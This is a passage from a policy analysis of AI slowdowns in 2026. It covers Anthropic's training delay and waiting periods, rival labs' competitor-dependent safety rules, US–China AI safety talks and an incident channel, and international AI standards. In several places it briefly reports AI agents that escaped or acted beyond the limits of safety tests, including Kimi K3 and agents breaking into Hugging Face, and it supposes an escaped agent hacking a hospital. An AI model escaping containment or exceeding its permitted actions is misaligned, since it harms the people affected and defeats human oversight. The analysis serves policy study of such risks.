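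He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its other research, and its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the postponed training run will presumably start with better ones than it would have in November.

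A company that launches its next product six weeks late may lose customers, even if AI as a whole reaches a dangerous level only three days later. The three-day estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the extra time. If better security prevents a thief from copying the model, the delay could be far more valuable than that estimate suggests.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. For a federal law, Amodei suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could extend. This slows the feedback loop directly, because a laboratory cannot use its newest system to speed up work on the next one until the period ends. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect on two milestones, full automation of AI research and automation of nearly all white-collar work.

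| Measure | Status | Median delay to automated AI research | Median delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the takeoff | Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days from January 2027, for every improvement | Proposed law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, and the larger estimates assume Congress acts almost immediately. They still suggest a short waiting period could achieve more than a single delayed training run, if companies keep to it. Anthropic called its own version an experiment, so the company could drop it.

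Some readers doubted that the six-week delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed to bigger sacrifices, including Anthropic moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. METR's staff inside the company can judge whether the delay was real better than outsiders can.

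### Earlier promises that depended on competitors

Anthropic's delay partly reverses the trend in company safety policies. Its 2023 policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it softened the policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to TIME, the new policy committed Anthropic to a delay only if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

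Two other laboratories had already made some of their precautions depend on what rivals did. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt some protocols only if others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its own framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

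These documents are better evidence about competition than most public statements, because the companies named it as a reason to weaken their own rules. The companies do not say which competitors they meant. Google and OpenAI both made their changes within three months of the release of DeepSeek's R1, so they may have had a Chinese company in mind. Kaplan's remark could refer to competitors in either country, although Anthropic's closest competitors in February 2026 were American.

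The 2023 policy would have bound Anthropic whatever its rivals did, but the company's leaders chose the six-week delay themselves, when it was at or near the front of the field. That is consistent with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a comfortable lead lets a developer take more care. A strong release by OpenAI or Google could therefore make Anthropic less willing to wait next time.

### Rivals at home and in China

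When he announced the delay, Amodei said that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and the delay sets it back the full six weeks. It would lose almost half of that lead but only 12 to 23 per cent of its lead over China, so a delay of this length matters more for its competition with the American rival.

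Competition between domestic companies can also make them more careful. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in it. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other outside assessors in November, weeks after Anthropic gave METR access, but it may not have been copying Anthropic. It had already agreed to outside evaluation when it signed the Accord in September, and it had its own accidents to explain.

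Amodei concedes that this strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and this pushes others to race too. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in persuading competitors to match them.

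Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He answers the objection that a slowdown would help China by arguing that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If the tighter controls worked, they would lengthen the lead that a slowdown uses up.

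The AI Futures Project agrees with Amodei on several domestic measures, including mandatory testing and waiting periods, but thinks he underestimates how much time safety will take. Its forecasters believe making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, much longer than any American lead. They would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

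The obstacles to a slowdown therefore depend on its length. A delay of weeks or a few months would be shorter than the American lead over China, which averages seven months on Epoch AI's measure. The main obstacles to such a delay are domestic: competition between laboratories, the antitrust risk of agreements between them, and a White House that prefers self-policing. Congress could remove the first two by imposing the same waiting period on every company. A 60- to 90-day period is projected to delay white-collar automation by up to five months, which would use up most of a seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might slow down too, because they learn partly from American models and would have to wait longer for new ones to copy. A slowdown of several years would be very hard to sustain without China's agreement.

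## US and Chinese talks on AI safety and the contest over technical standards

China is far from agreeing to a long slowdown, because the US and Chinese governments have only recently resumed talks on AI. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither commitment limits how fast either country develops AI. Meanwhile, the two countries compete over technical standards, which influence how companies everywhere test and manage AI.

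### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done.

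Officials did not meet for a second round. The most concrete result of that period was an agreement between the two leaders, in Lima in November 2024, that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration reopened the subject at the Beijing summit of May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported a plan for a protocol to keep terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. The incidents with runaway AI agents that summer involved both American and Chinese companies, so each government had an example from its own industry. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) includes Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended limits of a safety test.

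In September, the United States and China held their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office (Laurie Chen, Reuters, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, 2026, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*), and Xinhua called the exchanges candid and constructive (2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*).

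Trump and Xi approved the result in Washington later that week. The official summaries almost match. The American fact sheet, excerpted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House announced that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list still uses "AI". It also records that the two armed forces would complete a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

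Bessent and He also run the trade negotiations between their countries. That role lets them take AI issues directly to their leaders, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could disrupt the AI talks. Neither man's staff tests AI models, so any technical work will depend on other agencies.

### What the November round produced

Each side described what it wanted from the next round. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent expected the two governments to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave three aims in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*:

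- a common scale for grading AI risks, including a definition of a "major risk";
- rules for the incident channel, covering which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country does not report;
- a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI governance.

A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said time had been very short in September and the two sides had left the specifics for November.

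Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The main AI result that Bessent announced afterwards was that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the interview, published in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement.

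The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima one, which covered only nuclear weapons, but much vaguer. For example, if software picks 500 targets and an officer approves the list in one minute, a human is involved, but nobody has checked the targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the summit that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

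The evidence for a wider agreement is weak. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed the leaders had agreed on basic safety measures, but Bessent did not describe any such package when he discussed the trip's achievements the next day. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. By early December, no rules for the channel, no common risk scale and no exchange of test methods had become public. Officials may have made progress in private, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

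### Agreements that need little trust

Some safety measures help a country even if it distrusts its rival. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory escaped during a test and broke into an American hospital's computers, American officials would see an attack from China and might suspect the Chinese state. A quick warning from China with technical details would help them stop the agent and give them a reason not to retaliate. China would want the same warning if an American agent attacked a Chinese bank. Sending such warnings would not slow either country's research.

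Warnings are useful only if both sides know when to send them. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents require one. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have required a warning to Beijing, because an American company's agents attacked another American company. The threshold needs to be high enough to spare officials reports of every minor malfunction, but low enough that the first warning arrives before the damage.

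Laboratories also have reasons not to report failures. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that whoever discloses a failure bears the burden and may reveal weaknesses to attackers, while everyone else benefits. A laboratory may report less to its own government if it expects officials to pass the details to a foreign rival. Officials could reduce this problem by sharing what an agent did and how to block it, but not how the laboratory trained it.

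The table compares the main subjects of discussion.

| Subject | Could a country benefit without trusting its rival? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Yes, if the warning is accurate enough to act on | Agreed in principle; no public rules |
| Keeping models from terrorists and criminals | Mostly, because each secures its own models | Discussed since May; no published protocol |
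| Test methods | Yes, because each can run the tests itself | The United States expected an exchange; none announced |
| Human control of military action | Partly; breaches would be hard to see | Spoken understanding, as described by Bessent |
| Limits on capability | No; cheating could bring a large advantage | Not agreed |
| Inspection of laboratories and data centres | It is a substitute for trust, but exposes secrets | Not agreed |

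Keeping models from terrorists and criminals seems the easiest aim for the two governments to share, since neither wants such groups to have a biological weapon. But this aim conflicts with China's practice of publishing model weights, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Brookings lists open models among the issues that the talks still have to settle. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Washington was exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to the most capable ones.

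Testing methods are easier to share than models. American scientists could show Chinese scientists how to check whether an AI agent tries to leave its test environment, and each side could then test its own systems in private. Both sides would have to keep some test questions secret, to keep the tests reliable and because a detailed biological weapons test could teach its readers something dangerous. Even modest technical agreements may take time. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the September negotiators to try to agree on basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

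Limits on capability are much harder to agree on, mainly because neither government wants them yet. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His statement is unusually direct evidence that competition with China limited what an American president would accept, although he opposes most AI regulation anyway. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. Xi's call committed him to little, since he did not offer to limit Chinese models.

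Inspection would also expose secrets. To check a limit on training, inspectors would need to know how many chips a data centre holds and what the chips are being used for. American officials would use this information to enforce export controls, and Chinese officials would want to hide it. Governments could start with less intrusive checks, such as satellite pictures and electricity records, but these reveal less about how a laboratory is using its chips.

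### Reasons for hope and doubt

Most supporters of the talks have modest hopes. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, accept that the two countries are not ready to slow down but think they have plenty to discuss. Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund expected little from the September summit but thought it could lay the groundwork for more serious coordination later. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating.

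Although their governments distrust each other, American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum on AI informed by that precedent. They think such forums last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something from taking part.

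The maritime agreement has lasted since 1998, but it has failed when relations were worst. China cancelled meetings under it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023 China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI incident could easily happen during a similar quarrel. A channel in which technicians exchange routine reports every month might survive such a quarrel better than a telephone line between ministers.

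Sceptics also doubt that the two governments can carry out what their leaders announce. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support yields "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. The November round fits that warning so far. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, writes for Tsinghua CISS that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape many of the proposals. She worries that strategic competition will overshadow the talks. Semafor describes other sceptics who think a dialogue could backfire, and the disagreement does not follow party lines.

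The two sides also disagree about why they are talking. Bessent thinks Beijing is willing to talk because the United States is ahead, and he doubts that the two sides would be talking in the same way if China had an equally large lead, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Both explanations flatter the side that gives them, and the summer's incidents gave each government a reason to talk regardless of who was ahead.

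Some experts in Domino Theory's article feared that tighter export controls would antagonise China and endanger the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips abroad. Xi met Trump anyway and, by Bessent's account, agreed on military AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips among the disputes they left unresolved. The controls did not end the dialogue, but they may have done harm that outsiders cannot see, such as preventing a deal on test methods.

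### How countries write AI standards

Technical standards offer another way for rivals to cooperate. The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It is the AI branch of a joint committee on information technology run by ISO and IEC, two standards organisations based in Geneva. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities and government. Companies usually pay for their own experts, so large companies can have more influence than small ones or campaign groups.

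A member proposes a standard, and if enough countries support it and offer experts, a working group writes a draft. Countries comment on the draft and the group revises it, often several times. To pass the main vote, a draft needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If 30 members vote, eight negative votes are enough to stop it. The United States and China have one vote each, so neither can pass or block a standard alone. A country can still gain influence by proposing early drafts, supplying skilled editors and persuading smaller members.

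National affiliations in SC 42 can be less clear than talk of a contest suggests. The American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, runs the committee's secretariat. But the committee first met in Beijing, in April 2018, and its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei at the time.

Several other bodies write standards or test methods.

| Body | Who controls it | What it does |
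|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Commerce Department | Tests models and helps industry write voluntary standards |
| Standardization Administration of China | Chinese government | Oversees national standards and represents China at ISO |
| TC260 | Chinese government | Writes cybersecurity standards, including those for generative AI |
| International network of AI safety institutes | The EU and nine countries, including the US, Britain and Japan | Compares test methods and runs joint tests |
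| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Proposed by China, with a headquarters in Shanghai | Would coordinate AI development and governance |

The Biden administration created the American body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration gave it its present name in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also told it to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It still tests models for dangerous abilities, but it must now also promote American industry.

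The network of safety institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 without China. In an exercise led by Singapore, members tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Swahili, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker than in English. At the end of 2025, the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement" and "evaluation". China's counterpart, a group of research institutions known as CnAISDA, has not joined. Members can still test Chinese models, as American and British officials did with Kimi K3, but they can't compare methods with the people who built China's tests.

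Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. Asia Times reports that at the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. These partnerships could give Chinese proposals more votes at ISO, or make Chinese test methods familiar to governments that have none of their own, but they do not by themselves give China control of standards.

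### Whether a foreign standard is the real threat

Bessent has argued that the real threat to AI safety is another nation setting the global standard. This is partly plausible, because poorer countries with few technical experts often copy international standards into their own rules. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency whose standards many governments in Africa, Asia and the Middle East adopt. Companies that sell surveillance equipment may write standards that leave out protections for the people under surveillance.

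Chinese standards for chatbots also define safety differently. TC260's requirements of February 2024 list 31 risks, and the first group covers content that violates "core socialist values". A chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer. If another country adopted this test unchanged, a company could improve its score by censoring political criticism. That would harm free speech, and the government would learn very little from the score about whether the model could break out of a data centre.

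However, Bessent's claim is weak as an account of the greatest threat to safety. American models caused most of the summer's known incidents, and no foreign standard had made them less safe. The more immediate problem was that nobody had a tested and binding standard for containing such agents. An American victory in the contest would not fill that gap, because the United States has no mandatory federal frontier-model standard to export. One nation also cannot set the global standard at ISO without broad support.

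The claim makes more sense as an argument about trade. A company that helps write a standard can steer it towards methods it already uses, so its competitors have to change their products. That is a good reason for the United States to send experts to SC 42. But an American standard would not necessarily be safer than a foreign one, because safety depends on what the standard requires and whether companies follow it.

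### When rivalry damages standards

Rivalry has delayed and split technical standards before. China developed its own standard for third-generation mobile phones, TD-SCDMA, partly to reduce the fees it paid to foreign patent holders. China did not issue 3G licences until January 2009, years after Japan and much of Europe, partly because the technology needed time to mature. Chinese customers waited longer for faster phones, but Chinese companies gained skills that helped them with later standards.

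American policy has caused damage too. Washington put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019 to weaken the company, but the measure also reduced American influence over technical standards for about a year. Some American companies stopped sharing technical information in standards meetings that Huawei attended, because their lawyers feared breaching export controls. Huawei could still contribute. The Commerce Department corrected the problem in June 2020 with a rule that let companies share technology with Huawei to write standards.

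AI standards offer a better example so far. In December 2023, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. To meet it, a company must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and effects on people, keep records, and correct problems. An independent auditor can then certify the company. Experts from many countries, including the United States and China, wrote the standard and finished it more than a year after Washington introduced its controls on advanced chips.

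American companies and the Chinese government both use the resulting standard. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic obtained certificates within about a year of its publication, and China adopted the text as a national standard, GB/T 45081, in late 2024. The adoption fits Beijing's general policy. Its 2021 plan for standards aimed to convert more than 85 per cent of international standards into Chinese ones, which is inconsistent with wanting a separate system for everything.

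Rivalry did not split ISO/IEC 42001, and there is no clear sign that it delayed or hastened the work. The standard was published five and a half years after the committee first met, which is not unusual for a new field, because a single standard often takes three years and the committee also had to agree on basic terms. The clearest split came from Europe, over legal purpose rather than technological leadership. European standards bodies wrote their own quality management standard for the AI Act because ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company pursue its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people from unsafe products.

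ISO/IEC 42001 was also an easy standard to agree on because it sets no limit on capability and requires no company to reveal its test results to a rival. A certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risks, not that its model is safe, so a laboratory could hold one while training a system it cannot control. A standard that defined when an agent was too dangerous to release would affect the competition directly. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss a similar subject, what developers must do before they release a system.
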